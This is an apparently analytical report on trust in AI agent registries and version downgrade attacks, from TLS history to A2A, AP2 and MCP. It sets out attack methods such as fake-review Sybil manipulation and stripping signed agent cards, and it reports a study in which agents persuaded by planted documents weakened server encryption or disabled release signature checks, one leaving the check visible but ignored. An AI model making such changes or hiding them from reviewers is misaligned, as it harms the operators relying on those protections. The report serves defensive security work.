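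Central registries can partly answer the objection by publishing their criteria and allowing appeals. The MCP registry does both, though appeals go to the same maintainers who made the decision. Clients can also use several registries, but this helps Harbour's smaller competitors only if clients actually do it. A registry that nearly every travel company searches can exclude a hotel from the market even if it has no formal monopoly.

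A single operator's failure is easier to contain when the registry goes offline than when it publishes false entries. Singh and colleagues describe MCP clients that copy the registry's data and keep working from the copy. The charter's uptime target allows almost nine hours of outage a year, which would barely affect such a client. Copies don't protect against false entries, and may preserve them after the registry has corrected them.

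*InterSAGE* acknowledges that a compromise of its Global Agent Registry "would be catastrophic", since that registry signs every agent's identity. An operator could run the registry centrally, as a federation or on a shared ledger, but the paper leaves agreements between several such registries to future work. Its claimed security proofs assume that the registry is honest and its main key is safe. It is a position paper with no adversarial evaluation, and it leaves formal verification to later work. It describes what a trustworthy registry could sign but gives very little evidence about who should be trusted to run one.

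A federation can still have a single weak point. OpenAgenet has many registrars, but each of its domains depends on one Root. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* proposes a design with a similar weak point in the Agent Root's list of approved registries. An attacker who controlled that list could add a malicious registry or remove an honest one. AGNTCY's distributed directory avoids a central list, but as a result nobody can withdraw a dangerous record everywhere.

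### Fake identities and bought endorsements

Open registries avoid dependence on an operator, but their evidence has to be good enough for clients to use, and so far ERC-8004's is not. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that declared at least one service. The registry for independent checks of agents' work had not been deployed on any of the three.

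The feedback registry's one firm rule is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate that agent. The owner can get around this by creating another account. Xiong and colleagues detected signs, on a large scale, of Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many false identities to gain influence.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
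| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers inferred coordination from behaviour, so some of the reviewers may be genuine. But *AgentValve* (2026) reports from the same study that more than 98 per cent of the review records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a client usually can't tell whether a reviewer ever used the agent.

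Averaging makes manipulation easier still, because the registry accepts ratings far outside any normal scale. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to a target *t* with a single rating of

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

Suppose Harbour has nine ratings that average 90 out of 100. To lower that average to 10, a rival would need to submit one rating of −710 (10 × 10 − 9 × 90). The most heavily rated agent in the study had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero.

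Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 and using the median would stop that trick, but false ratings would still be too cheap. To control the median of 1,552 honest ratings, an attacker would need 1,553 false ones, which would cost about four dollars in fees at Base's median price. The ratings also aren't comparable, because some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, while the tag "revenues" held sums of money. An agent's identity is also a transferable token, so someone could buy an established agent along with its good ratings.

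Under ERC-8004, clients are meant to choose which reviewers to count, with separate services rating the reviewers. The standard does not present the raw average as a trust score. Xiong and colleagues found that these rating services did not yet exist. If they did, clients would have to decide which ones to trust, and the services would do much of the curator's job.

NANDA's designers propose calculating trust from the network of relationships between agents. Their formula is **T** = α**WT** + (1 − α)**e**, where **T** holds the agents' scores, **W** the trust they place in one another, **e** their starting trust, and α a number between 0 and 1. They suggest that all agents could start with equal trust, but they also define **W** so that each row adds up to 1. Under those two conditions, the formula gives every agent the same score. The paper also offers unconvincing evidence for decentralisation.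 It reports that 73 per cent of "high-consciousness agents" operate in decentralised environments, but no accepted test measures an agent's consciousness.

*AgentValve* has a more promising answer to fake identities. Each agent extends limited credit to agents it already has reason to trust, and the system limits payments by the credit that honest agents have extended. If honest agents have extended €500 in total to a group that an attacker controls, adding a thousand more fake agents to the group does not raise the limit. To raise it, the attacker has to win over an honest agent, which is harder than opening an account. But an honest newcomer with no relationships has no credit either, so a new hotel would need someone to vouch for it.

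The measurements cover only ERC-8004's first few months, and none of this evidence shows that open registries must fail. But clients have few successful examples to follow. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that decentralised governance has not yet had real adoption in mainstream AI.

### The weakest registry in a federation

In a federation, a malicious agent needs to get past only one registry. Agent Community makes this objection to ARD, arguing that "the weakest registry in the federation sets the floor".

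The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose a federation has 20 registries, each with a 2 per cent chance of wrongly admitting a particular malicious agent. If the agent applies to all of them and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one admits it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A real attacker would probably do better by looking for the member with the laxest checks. If that member admits half of all malicious applicants, the overall risk is at least 50 per cent, however careful the other 19 are.

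Clients can avoid this by treating a referral only as a lead. *Federation and cross-registry discovery*, guidance from a small registry project, tells clients not to inherit trust from the registry that referred them and to verify the destination separately. The travel agent might accept the hotel association's listings in full, but use another member's listings only to look up prices. This makes a federation less convenient, because each client has to decide how far to trust each member.

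A federation could also require two members to approve an agent independently. In the example with 20 equally careful registries, the chance of a malicious agent getting through would fall from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if the registries examined the same documents or used the same scanner, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Honest applicants would also have to pass two reviews, which is a heavier burden for a small hotel than for Harbour. The travel company could reasonably demand the second approval only from agents that will receive passport or payment details.

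## What a version downgrade attack is

A version downgrade attack makes two parties use an older or weaker version of a protocol than the best one both support and would accept. Software that supports several versions has to choose one for each connection, and an attacker who can interfere at that point may be able to influence the choice. The travel agent may therefore use an old version to talk to Harbour's booking agent, even if two registries have approved the booking agent.

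More exactly, let C be the set of versions the client accepts and S the set the server accepts. Both sides follow a rule that picks the best version the two sets have in common:

v* = best(C ∩ S)

A downgrade succeeds if the client and server complete a session on a version worse than v* because an attacker interfered. An attacker who only breaks the connection causes a denial of service, which anyone who controls the network can do.

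Suppose both sides accept 1.0 and 0.3, and the client opens by sending an unprotected list of its versions. (A2A works differently, with versions in the agent card and a request header.) The attack takes four steps:

1. The client offers {1.0, 0.3}.
2. The attacker intercepts the offer, deletes 1.0 and forwards {0.3}.
3. The server picks the best version it shares with that offer, which is 0.3, and replies.
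4. The client finds 0.3 in its own set and continues.

Neither program has made a mistake. The server has treated the client as an old one, and the client has treated the server the same way. The result depends on what each side is willing to accept:

| Client accepts | Server accepts | Version without an attacker | Worst an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0 | Force 0.3 |
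| 1.0 | 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0 | Block the connection |
| 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Block the connection |
| 1.0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Block the connection |

Adding support for 1.0 therefore doesn't protect two parties that still accept 0.3. A genuine old server would send the same reply as in step 3, so a client that wants to work with old servers has to accept it. The attack is also easier because the two sides usually choose a version before they have keys to check each other's messages. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard for web encryption, warns designers that an active attacker can add, remove or replace parts of the opening messages until the two sides have authenticated them.

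### Similar events with different causes

In the last row of the table, the server supports only 0.3, so 0.3 is the best common version. This is honest fallback, because no attacker caused it. The session is still as weak as a downgraded one, and the client may not be able to tell the two apart from a single connection.

A software rollback changes what a party supports. Harbour's engineers might reinstall last month's release because the new one crashes, or an intruder might install an old release with a known flaw. The two sides then correctly agree on 0.3, so protecting their negotiation would not help.

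In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid message and sends it again, perhaps to make the same booking twice. The attacker doesn't need to change the protocol version. TLS 1.3 protects strongly against downgrades, but Rescorla warns that attackers can replay data sent in its optional early mode to duplicate a purchase or a transfer.

An attacker can also remove an optional protection without changing the version, for example by deleting the signature from an agent card. Refusing old versions doesn't prevent this. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines downgrade more broadly, to cover the whole "mode" of a connection, meaning its version, algorithms and parameters. By that definition, forcing a weaker cipher within one version is also a downgrade, as in the FREAK and Logjam attacks on web encryption.

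### POODLE and the browsers that tried again

TLS and its predecessor, SSL, begin with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a version, a set of ciphers and fresh keys. At the end, each side sends a "Finished" message containing a checksum of the handshake, computed with a secret the two have just established. If an attacker has changed the client's offer, the checksums don't match and the connection fails.

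Browsers bypassed this protection to cope with faulty servers. Some old servers dropped the connection when a client offered a version they didn't recognise, instead of replying with an older one, so browsers tried again with successively older versions. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the "downgrade dance". An attacker could make the browser offer SSL 3.0 by blocking every attempt that offered TLS. The Finished messages still matched, because they covered only the last attempt, and nothing authenticated the failed attempts or the reason for them.

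A flaw in SSL 3.0 let the attacker steal login cookies. When SSL 3.0 used a block cipher, its integrity check didn't cover the padding at the end of a message. The attacker ran a script in the victim's browser to send requests of a chosen length, then copied an encrypted block containing an unknown cookie byte over the block of padding. The server accepted the altered message about once in 256 attempts. Each acceptance revealed one byte, so stealing a 16-byte cookie would take about 4,096 requests.

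*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardised the fix, a signal that tells the server when a client is falling back to an older version. A client that retries with an older version adds a special value to its list of ciphers. A server that recognises this value refuses the connection if it supports a higher version than the one offered. A server too old to recognise the value ignores it and continues with the connection.

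Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker blocks the first connection attempt. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and includes the signal, and the server refuses because it could have used 1.2. The attacker can't delete the signal undetected, because it is part of the handshake that the Finished messages cover. This fix requires every version in use to authenticate its handshake properly, and both sides to have updated their software. Möller and colleagues note that if either side had not updated, the attack still worked as long as both allowed SSL 3.0 and the client still retried with it.

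### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography in software sold abroad, so SSL and early TLS included "export-grade" ciphers with keys of at most 512 bits. The rules later ended, but Bhargavan and colleagues report that about a quarter of web servers still supported these ciphers long after they were deprecated in 2000. *No more downgrades* summarises two attacks from 2015 that used them to reduce 2,048-bit keys to 512 bits.

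FREAK, from March 2015, exploited a bug in several TLS libraries. The attacker changed the browser's request to one for export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a signed 512-bit key. The browser had never offered that option and should have rejected the key, but the faulty libraries accepted it. *A Messy State of the Union* attributes such flaws to code that handled each kind of handshake correctly on its own but combined them incorrectly.

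The server could not authenticate the browser's request when it arrived. The Finished messages should have exposed the change later, but the secret used to create them now depended on the weak key. An attacker who had factored that key could compute the secret and forge the messages. Factoring a key took about four days on a single large server, so the attack was practical where a website reused the same key. Updated browsers rejected export-grade keys they had not asked for, so the attacker could no longer compute the secret.

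Logjam, from May 2015, exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties compute a shared secret from public values and a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, an updated version of their 2015 paper, describe the attack:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the offer to the export-grade version.
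2. The server chooses a 512-bit prime and signs it along with its public value and the two sides' random values.
3. The attacker changes the server's reply to name ordinary Diffie-Hellman, but leaves the signed part alone.
4. The browser finds a valid signature and accepts the short prime.
5. The attacker computes the shared secret and forges the Finished messages.

The signature did not cover the name of the chosen cipher, so it was valid for both the export-grade exchange and the ordinary one. The researchers could compute the secret in time because so many servers used the same primes. After a week of preparation for each prime, they could break each connection in about 70 seconds. They kept Firefox connections open by sending harmless warning messages that reset the browser's timer. About 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption were vulnerable, and two primes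 accounted for 92 per cent of those.

Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. The server's signature still did not cover the cipher, but the attacker could no longer compute the secret quickly enough to forge the Finished messages, so the browser could again use them to detect the tampering.

### What TLS 1.3 changed

In TLS 1.3, the server signs a record of the handshake that includes the client's full offer and the server's choice, so changing the offer invalidates the signature. This is stronger than relying on the Finished messages alone, because the signing key exists before the connection begins and an attacker can't weaken it by forcing a weak cipher or prime.

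However, this protection applies only if both sides use TLS 1.3. Bhargavan and colleagues found that, in the tenth draft of the standard, an attacker could still force a connection back to TLS 1.2 and attack it there. They worked with the standard's designers on a fix that would also work in TLS 1.2. The server would include its highest supported version in the random value it sends at the start of every handshake.

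The final standard uses a simpler marker. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates TLS 1.2, it sets the last eight bytes of its random value to `44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01`. The first seven bytes spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A client that offered TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it receives this marker, because the marker shows that the server also supports 1.3. Older clients treat the bytes as random and continue.

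The attacker can't remove the marker, because the server's signature in TLS 1.2 covers both random values. But some TLS 1.2 connections use static RSA, an older method in which the server doesn't sign the random values, and Rescorla notes that the marker gives no protection there. The standard also advises clients against retrying with older versions, the practice that made POODLE possible.

### Downgrade resilience

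Bhargavan and colleagues turned the idea of resisting these attacks into a formal definition. Each party has a configuration, which contains the modes it accepts, its preferences and the keys it expects its peer to use. A function called Nego takes the two configurations and returns the mode the parties would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade secure if, whenever one party completes a session with the other, the mode it used is

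mode = Nego(client's configuration, server's configuration)

even when an attacker controls the network. The definition allows a negligible chance of failure, since an attacker could in theory guess a key. In the earlier example, Nego returns 1.0, so a protocol that lets an attacker bring about a completed session on 0.3 fails the test.

The main condition for preventing a downgrade is that the parties authenticate the negotiation with something that stays strong whichever mode the attacker tries to force. This usually means accepting only the peer's genuine keys and strong signature algorithms. A careful party can then protect a peer that still supports broken ciphers. If both sides accept an entirely insecure mode, cryptography can't protect them, because the attacker can impersonate each to the other within that mode and make every check succeed.

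In a small example from the paper, one party offers a strong and a weak option for the key exchange, and the other signs the option it chooses. An attacker deletes the strong option from the offer, so the second party signs the weak one. The first party did offer that option and the signature is genuine, so the session completes. Signing both the offer and the choice would prevent this. SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, passes the paper's test when both sides use public-key authentication, because each side signs all the messages that determine the mode. TLS up to version 1.2 generally fails the test.

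If a protocol is downgrade secure, two parties can safely support a weak mode that they would never choose on their own. Harbour could keep version 0.3 for its oldest clients without weakening its connections with newer ones.

The definition assumes that both parties are honest about what they support. A malicious peer can claim to support only 0.3, and no signature over the negotiation will reveal the lie. The proofs also cover only simplified models extracted by hand from the specifications, so an implementation bug like the one behind FREAK could still undermine a sound protocol.

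### Four defences and what they cost

Authenticating the offers preserves the most compatibility. Both sides sign or otherwise protect what each offered as well as what they chose. Old peers can still connect, but without the protection. However, a proxy between the two sides that removes versions it can't handle will now break the connection, even if its owner meant no harm.

Connections can also fail when only some servers in a group have been updated. A client may first reach an old server that rejects the new version, then retry with the fallback signal and reach an updated server, which will refuse the connection. Moeller and Langley recommend upgrading every machine with the new version switched off, and turning it on only when no faulty old software remains. They also let clients leave out the signal while a new version is being introduced, which avoids failed connections but allows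 downgrades from that version to the one before it.

**A version floor** is the oldest version a party will accept, whatever the peer offers. It is simple and works even when a peer falsely claims to support only an old version. But it also excludes every honest peer that supports only versions below the floor. If 40 of the travel company's 200 hotels run only 0.3, a floor of 1.0 excludes all 40. The company could exclude less by requiring 1.0 for bookings and payments and still accepting 0.3 for price enquiries.

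**Remembering what a peer supported** sets a separate minimum version for each peer. Once the travel agent has completed an authenticated session with Harbour on 1.0, it refuses 0.3 from Harbour. Hotels that still run old software stay reachable, but this doesn't protect the first contact with a hotel. If Harbour has to go back to older software, the travel agent will reject its genuine connections until the record expires or someone clears it. A short expiry time limits these outages but gives an attacker another chance each time a record expires.

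Some TLS clients stored the highest version a server appeared to support and started there next time. If an attacker had caused the earlier failures, the stored version would be too low, and the client would keep using it. Moeller and Langley therefore require a client to erase the stored version when the server reports an inappropriate fallback.

Retiring old versions protects everyone who removes them, even if they never set a minimum version. It also cuts off any peer that cannot upgrade, so operators tend to delay it. In 2016, Bhargavan and colleagues reported that 10 per cent of web servers still supported SSL 2, which had been known to be insecure for many years. The current TLS standard forbids the use of SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1. The IETF document that deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 also declared Moeller and Langley's fallback signal obsolete. A server whose operator ignores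 these rules will still accept the old versions, so a client must drop them itself to be protected.

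## Version downgrade between AI agents

In A2A, the client picks a protocol version from the list in the server's agent card and names it in every request, with no handshake to agree on it first. An attacker who wants the agents to use an older version can tamper with the card or the request, or make the client believe the newer version doesn't work.

### A2A's version rules

The A2A Protocol specification identifies a version by its first two numbers, so 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 count as the same version. Four rules decide which version a request uses:

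1. The card lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference, each with its own version, and the client must take the first one it supports.
2. The client must name its version in an `A2A-Version` header on every request, or in a parameter of the web address.
3. The server must treat a missing or empty value as 0.3, because 0.3 clients don't have to send the header.
4. The server must process the request under the rules of the named version, or return `VersionNotSupportedError` if the interface doesn't support it.

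Clients use the first entry in the list that they support, whatever its version number. Ghumare reproduces a sample card from the A2A project that lists gRPC 1.0, then gRPC 0.3, then JSON-RPC 1.0. A client that supports gRPC only at 0.3 but JSON-RPC at 1.0 would use gRPC 0.3, even with no attacker involved. An operator can get clients to use 1.0 wherever possible by putting every 1.0 entry above every 0.3 entry.

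A server's error reply can also lead a client to downgrade. In the specification's example, a client requests version 0.5, and the server's reply lists 0.3 as the only supported version. A client could then try again with 0.3. The specification advises clients that need the newest features to request specific versions and avoid automatic fallback, but the reason it gives is lost functionality, not security. Elsewhere it recommends fallback to alternative protocols, such as plain HTTP when gRPC fails. A developer who writes one fallback routine for the whole list may also let it drop from 1.0 to 0.3.

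The rules for extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol, are stricter. A web address identifies each extension, and a breaking change needs a new address. If a client requests a version of an extension that the server lacks, the server must not substitute an older one. It should continue without the extension, or return an error if its card marks the extension as required. A client whose security depends on an optional extension must therefore confirm that the server used it.

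### What a downgrade to 0.3 costs

A downgrade matters only if the older version protects less. The main differences, according to Ghumare and the release summary *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, are these:

| Protection | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Card signatures | A signature field, but no settled way to produce and check signatures | An exact procedure for both |
| Version labels | No version header from the client | A version on each interface and each request |
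| Extensions | Less explicit rules | Explicit versions and declarations of which extensions are required |
| Separation of customers on a shared server | No built-in label for the customer | A "tenant" label that the client repeats in each request |
| Order of replies | Servers tolerated mixtures of messages and task updates | Servers reject invalid mixtures |

Most of these changes reduce confusion more than they stop attackers. The tenant label, for instance, is only text from the client, so the server still has to check that the client may use it. TLS and access tokens are outside A2A's messages and work with either version. None of the changes fixes a flaw as serious as the one in SSL 3.0 that let attackers steal login cookies.

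The signature procedure is probably the most serious loss, because without it the client can't tell from a failed check whether anyone altered the card. A downgrade can also send requests through old code that the operator keeps only for compatibility and rarely tests.

### Four cases for one client and one server

Suppose the travel agent and Harbour's booking agent both support protocol versions 1.0 and 0.3, and Harbour serves both through JSON-RPC at one address. A permissive client accepts unsigned cards and falls back to 0.3 when 1.0 fails, and a permissive server accepts either version.

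A strict client requires a signature made with Harbour's pinned key and sets a minimum version of 1.0 for Harbour. A strict server sets the same minimum for the travel company, which it recognises by its access token. Both can still use 0.3 with other partners.

The outcomes in this table are derivations from the specification's rules, not test results.

| Case | Permissive pair | Strict pair | Where TLS already blocks an outsider |
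|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Session on 1.0 | Session on 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Attacker deletes the 1.0 entry from an unsigned card | Session on 0.3 | Client rejects the card | On a direct download from Harbour, but not in a directory's copy |
| Intermediary drops the version header | Server reads the request as 0.3, which usually causes an error | Server refuses the request | Everywhere, unless the intermediary decrypts the traffic |
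| Attacker induces an error and the client retries | Session on 0.3 | Client stops | Forged error replies, but not blocked connections |

The strict pair never uses version 0.3. In three of the four cases it gets no session, but anyone who controls the network could block the session anyway.

The TLS column applies only if the client checks the server's certificate. In that case, an outsider can't edit a card on its way from Harbour, remove a header or forge a reply. The outsider can still block connections, and a permissive client may take repeated failures as a sign that Harbour doesn't support 1.0. Browsers that retried failed connections with SSL 3.0 had the same weakness.

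Separate addresses can make this easier for the attacker. In the sample card, gRPC 1.0 uses port 50051 and gRPC 0.3 uses port 50052. TLS hides the contents of a connection but not its port, so an attacker could block the first port, leave the second open and wait for the client to fall back to 0.3. A2A's versioning rules also have no equivalent of the TLS fallback signal, so a server can't use a single request to distinguish an old client from one that has been forced onto 0.3. The client can avoid the problem by never treating a failed connection as evidence of which versions the server supports.

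### Deleting the signature along with the version

To delete the 1.0 entry from a signed card, the attacker also has to delete the signature, or the check will fail. Deleting both works against a client that checks the signature only if there is one.

The attack can also work against a client that requires signatures on 1.0 cards but not on older ones. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents a service that publishes a 0.3 card, describes a single `url` and a `preferredTransport` where a 1.0 card has a list of interfaces. An attacker could rewrite Harbour's card in this older layout, and the client would then not require a signature. The client should therefore decide whether to require a signature based on the peer, whatever the card's format.

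A strict client needs both a signature check and a version floor. Suppose Harbour once signed a card that offered only 0.3. An attacker could serve that old card and it might still verify, but a client with a floor of 1.0 would find no usable entry and stop. If the attacker instead changes the endpoint and leaves the versions alone, the card passes the floor but fails the signature check.

An altered card can also stay in use after the attack ends. The specification recommends that clients store cards and, once a copy expires, ask the server whether the card has changed by sending back its ETag, an identifier that arrived with it. An attacker who briefly controls Harbour's web server could serve an altered card with the genuine ETag. After Harbour recovers, its server would match the ETag to the real card and reply that nothing had changed, so the client would keep the altered card until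 Harbour next updated the real one. This attack, too, is inferred from the specification's rules. Checking the signature on stored copies would expose the alteration.

### Intermediaries that drop or translate versions

Dropping the version header alone rarely produces a working 0.3 session. According to its documentation, Clix, a commercial service with an A2A interface, treats any request without the header as 0.3. But the operation called `message/send` in 0.3 is called `SendMessage` in 1.0, so a server that applies the 0.3 rules to a 1.0 request should fail to recognise the operation and return an error. The danger is that a permissive client then retries with 0.3.

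Some servers make the mismatch easier to detect. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, a library for building agents, accepts versions 0.3 and 1.0, treats a missing version header as 0.3, and writes the version it used into its response. A client that asked for 1.0 can compare that version with the one it requested. This would expose a faulty proxy, though a malicious intermediary could rewrite the response as well.

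An intermediary that translates between protocol versions can make a session look normal to both sides. The travel agent sends 1.0 messages to the intermediary, which converts them to 0.3 for Harbour and converts the replies back. The travel agent receives only 1.0 messages, even if Harbour also supports 1.0 and didn't need the translation.

The translator may also lose information. The advice in version 1.0 is for programs to ignore fields they don't recognise, and a field with no equivalent in version 0.3 can't be translated. If that field carried a restriction on how Harbour could use the traveller's data, Harbour would not receive it.

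Card signatures expose some of these changes. To direct traffic to itself, the intermediary has to put its own address in Harbour's card, which breaks Harbour's signature. A client that pinned Harbour's key would reject the card. If the travel company chose to use the intermediary, it would have to accept a card signed by the intermediary and rely on the intermediary to report which version it uses with Harbour. The specification's versioning section sets duties for clients, servers and SDKs, but none for translators. The company therefore has to require this reporting itself and set a minimum version for the intermediary's connection to Harbour, which the company can't see.

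### A downgrade in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. Signed documents called mandates record what the user approved, and the agents can exchange their other messages over A2A. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay attacks.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how an attacker could push a purchase back to version 0.1:

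1. A shopping agent looks for a merchant, and an attacker on the discovery path answers first with an unverified agent card.
2. The card gives an address for the AP2 extension that differs from the genuine one by a single character, the digit 1 in place of the letter l.
3. The shopping agent compares the addresses loosely, accepts the look-alike and connects to the attacker's endpoint.
4. That endpoint supports only AP2 0.1, so the purchase goes ahead on 0.1.

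The session then lacks replay protection, which stops anyone from using a mandate twice, and context binding, which ties a mandate to the purchase it was for. If a traveller approved €300 for a hotel room, someone who obtained the mandate could try to charge her again or attach her approval to another purchase. Every later signature check would still succeed, because her signature is genuine.

The attack works only if the shopping agent matches the address loosely and accepts the older version before it begins to validate AP2's signed documents. The attacker must also be able to alter A2A messages or reach an exposed interface. The attack doesn't depend on MCP, a marketplace or a team of agents, so it applies to all five deployment designs in the study.

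Aviv and colleagues recommend that the shopping agent compare the address exactly with a pinned value or use a signed card, and end the transaction on any mismatch. Exact matching prevents the downgrade because the address identifies the extension's version. An impostor could still copy the correct address and run version 0.2, and the agent could detect this only by checking a signature against a trusted key. Requiring version 0.2 or later would also have stopped this downgrade, even if the agent had accepted the look-alike address.

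The researchers catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated this one among the eight most serious, assuming no mitigations. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. Their demonstration shows the attack can work, but not how many real shopping agents match addresses loosely. The flaw seems easy to find in source code. In a test setup with several agents on each side, their scanner's static checks detected it in all five runs, while its live attack tests detected it in two.

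### Persuading an agent to weaken a server

An attacker can also persuade whoever maintains a server to change its settings, without interfering with the negotiation. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) tested whether AI agents that had read plausible technical advice would weaken a server's key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key.

The server used SSH with a post-quantum key exchange, which protects against someone who records encrypted traffic today and decrypts it years later with a quantum computer. If an agent removes this protection, the server still starts and clients still connect, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change.

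In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 edited a simplified server configuration after retrieving a document. The document claimed that the post-quantum method caused connection failures with older clients and recommended a conventional setting until someone fixed the problem. It didn't mention security or tell the model to ignore instructions. The control was a neutral document of similar length and style that made no recommendation. A fixed program, not a language model, judged each edited configuration.

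| Condition | Times the agent removed the protection |
|---|---|
| Compatibility advice in a document | 40 of 40 |
| Neutral document | 0 of 40 |
| Advice in a tool's description, with a harmless document | 40 of 40 |
| Advice about a real SSH configuration file | 20 of 20 |
| Ordinary maintenance requests with no attacker | 5 of 180 |
| Compatibility advice, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 |

The controls make it unlikely that the agent was careless with configuration files. The result also held in other software, with an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit removing the protection in 39 of 40 attempts. GPT-5.1 refused every time when the same request was worded as an open command to ignore its instructions, which suggests that it reacted to the wording and not to what the change would do.

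A prompt injection detector, a common defence, made no difference in the main experiment. An explicit policy in the prompt reduced successful attacks from 40 to 0, but it worked only for harms it named. When the attacker asked for a change to key lifetimes, which the policy didn't mention, the agent complied in 23 of 40 attempts.

The effect varied greatly between models, and resistance to one request did not carry over to another. In a second experiment, a document described a signature check in a software release process as unreliable. Claude Sonnet 5, which had never weakened the key exchange, disabled the check in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.1 did too, but it left the verification command in the file and made the process ignore the result, so a reviewer who searched for the command would still have found it. A2A operators face a similar risk if they let agents edit the code that verifies cards.

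All 40 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as low as about 91 per cent. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, the test with the real file had only 20 attempts, and none of the experiments used A2A. Han does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

This kind of downgrade changes what the server supports, as a software rollback does, so protecting the negotiation doesn't help. If someone persuaded Harbour's maintenance agent to remove 1.0 from its card, Harbour would sign the new card with its real key. The travel agent's version floor would still stop the connection. But if someone persuaded the travel company's agent to lower that floor, no A2A check would detect the change.

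Changes to version floors and signature rules therefore need approval from a person, or a fixed check that the agent can't edit. Han recommends retesting the security property after each change. Of six harmful changes he constructed, a check of the edited file caught two and a check of the server's reported settings caught four. Real test connections caught all six, provided they imitated the right client. For Harbour, this would mean connecting as a 1.0 client after every update and confirming that the session uses 1.0.

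### Rollback protection in four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares protection against version downgrades in the protocols MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora. In Agora, agents agree on how to communicate by exchanging "protocol documents", each identified by a hash.

| Protocol | Weakness | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | No version pinning or compulsory signing, so operators can easily redeploy an old server | Flaws return after operators have fixed them |
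| A2A | Backward compatibility, with no memory of earlier sessions | Old errors return in one agent, but OAuth limits the spread |
| Agora | Agents may accept old protocol documents, and nobody governs them centrally | Agents communicate under outdated, insecure rules |
| ANP | Version hints, but optional enforcement | Negotiation becomes less reliable but continues |

The researchers rate MCP and Agora as high risk for updates and maintenance overall, and ANP as relatively less risky. The comparison shows what each design leaves optional, but it doesn't reliably rank resistance to downgrade attacks, because the MCP entry is about reinstalling old software and the Agora entry is about what agents accept during negotiation. The researchers also treat A2A cards as unsigned and overestimate how well OAuth prevents downgrades, since a client can attach the same valid token to a version 0.3 request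 as to a version 1.0 request.

MCP's version handling has also moved closer to A2A's. Its November 2025 revision began each session with a version negotiation, which the July 2026 revision removed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, every request now carries its version, and the server accepts or rejects each one independently. An attacker no longer has a single opening message to alter. But MCP also has rules for working with older revisions, so a client that falls back too readily could still be vulnerable.

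None of these studies documents a version downgrade against AI agents outside a test environment. Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on the protocols' designs because there were few public deployments to examine. Han looked for removed signature checks in 9,659 release-automation files that agents had edited. Only 23 mentioned a signature-verification tool, and Han found no check that an agent had removed or disabled.

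A lack of reported downgrade attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. A successful downgrade looks like an ordinary connection from an old client, so an operator could have logged one without recognising it.

### Whether to keep supporting 0.3

The official SDKs reached 1.0 at different times, so some operators have to wait for theirs. Until they upgrade, their 0.3 clients get `VersionNotSupportedError` from any agent that supports only 1.0. Ghumare therefore advises server operators to list a second interface for 0.3 and turn on the SDK's compatibility mode. The Python SDK supports both versions over all three standard bindings.

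Compatibility can also help security. With a compatibility mode, Harbour can move its up-to-date partners to 1.0 immediately and stay connected to the others. Otherwise, it might delay the upgrade for everyone, or take bookings from older partners by email, where it has no signed cards or access tokens.

One reason to refuse 0.3 is that every attack in the earlier table needs at least one side to accept it. A2A's treatment of missing headers adds to the risk, because a faulty proxy can accidentally turn a 1.0 request into a 0.3 request. Supporting both versions also means maintaining two sets of code, and attackers can choose the one with more bugs. If Harbour keeps 0.3 for one small partner, permissive clients that could use 1.0 also remain exposed.

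Whether an agent should accept an older protocol version depends on how much harm a downgrade could do. It seems reasonable to accept version 0.3 for price enquiries but not for payments, particularly if the payments depend on an extension whose old version lacks replay protection.

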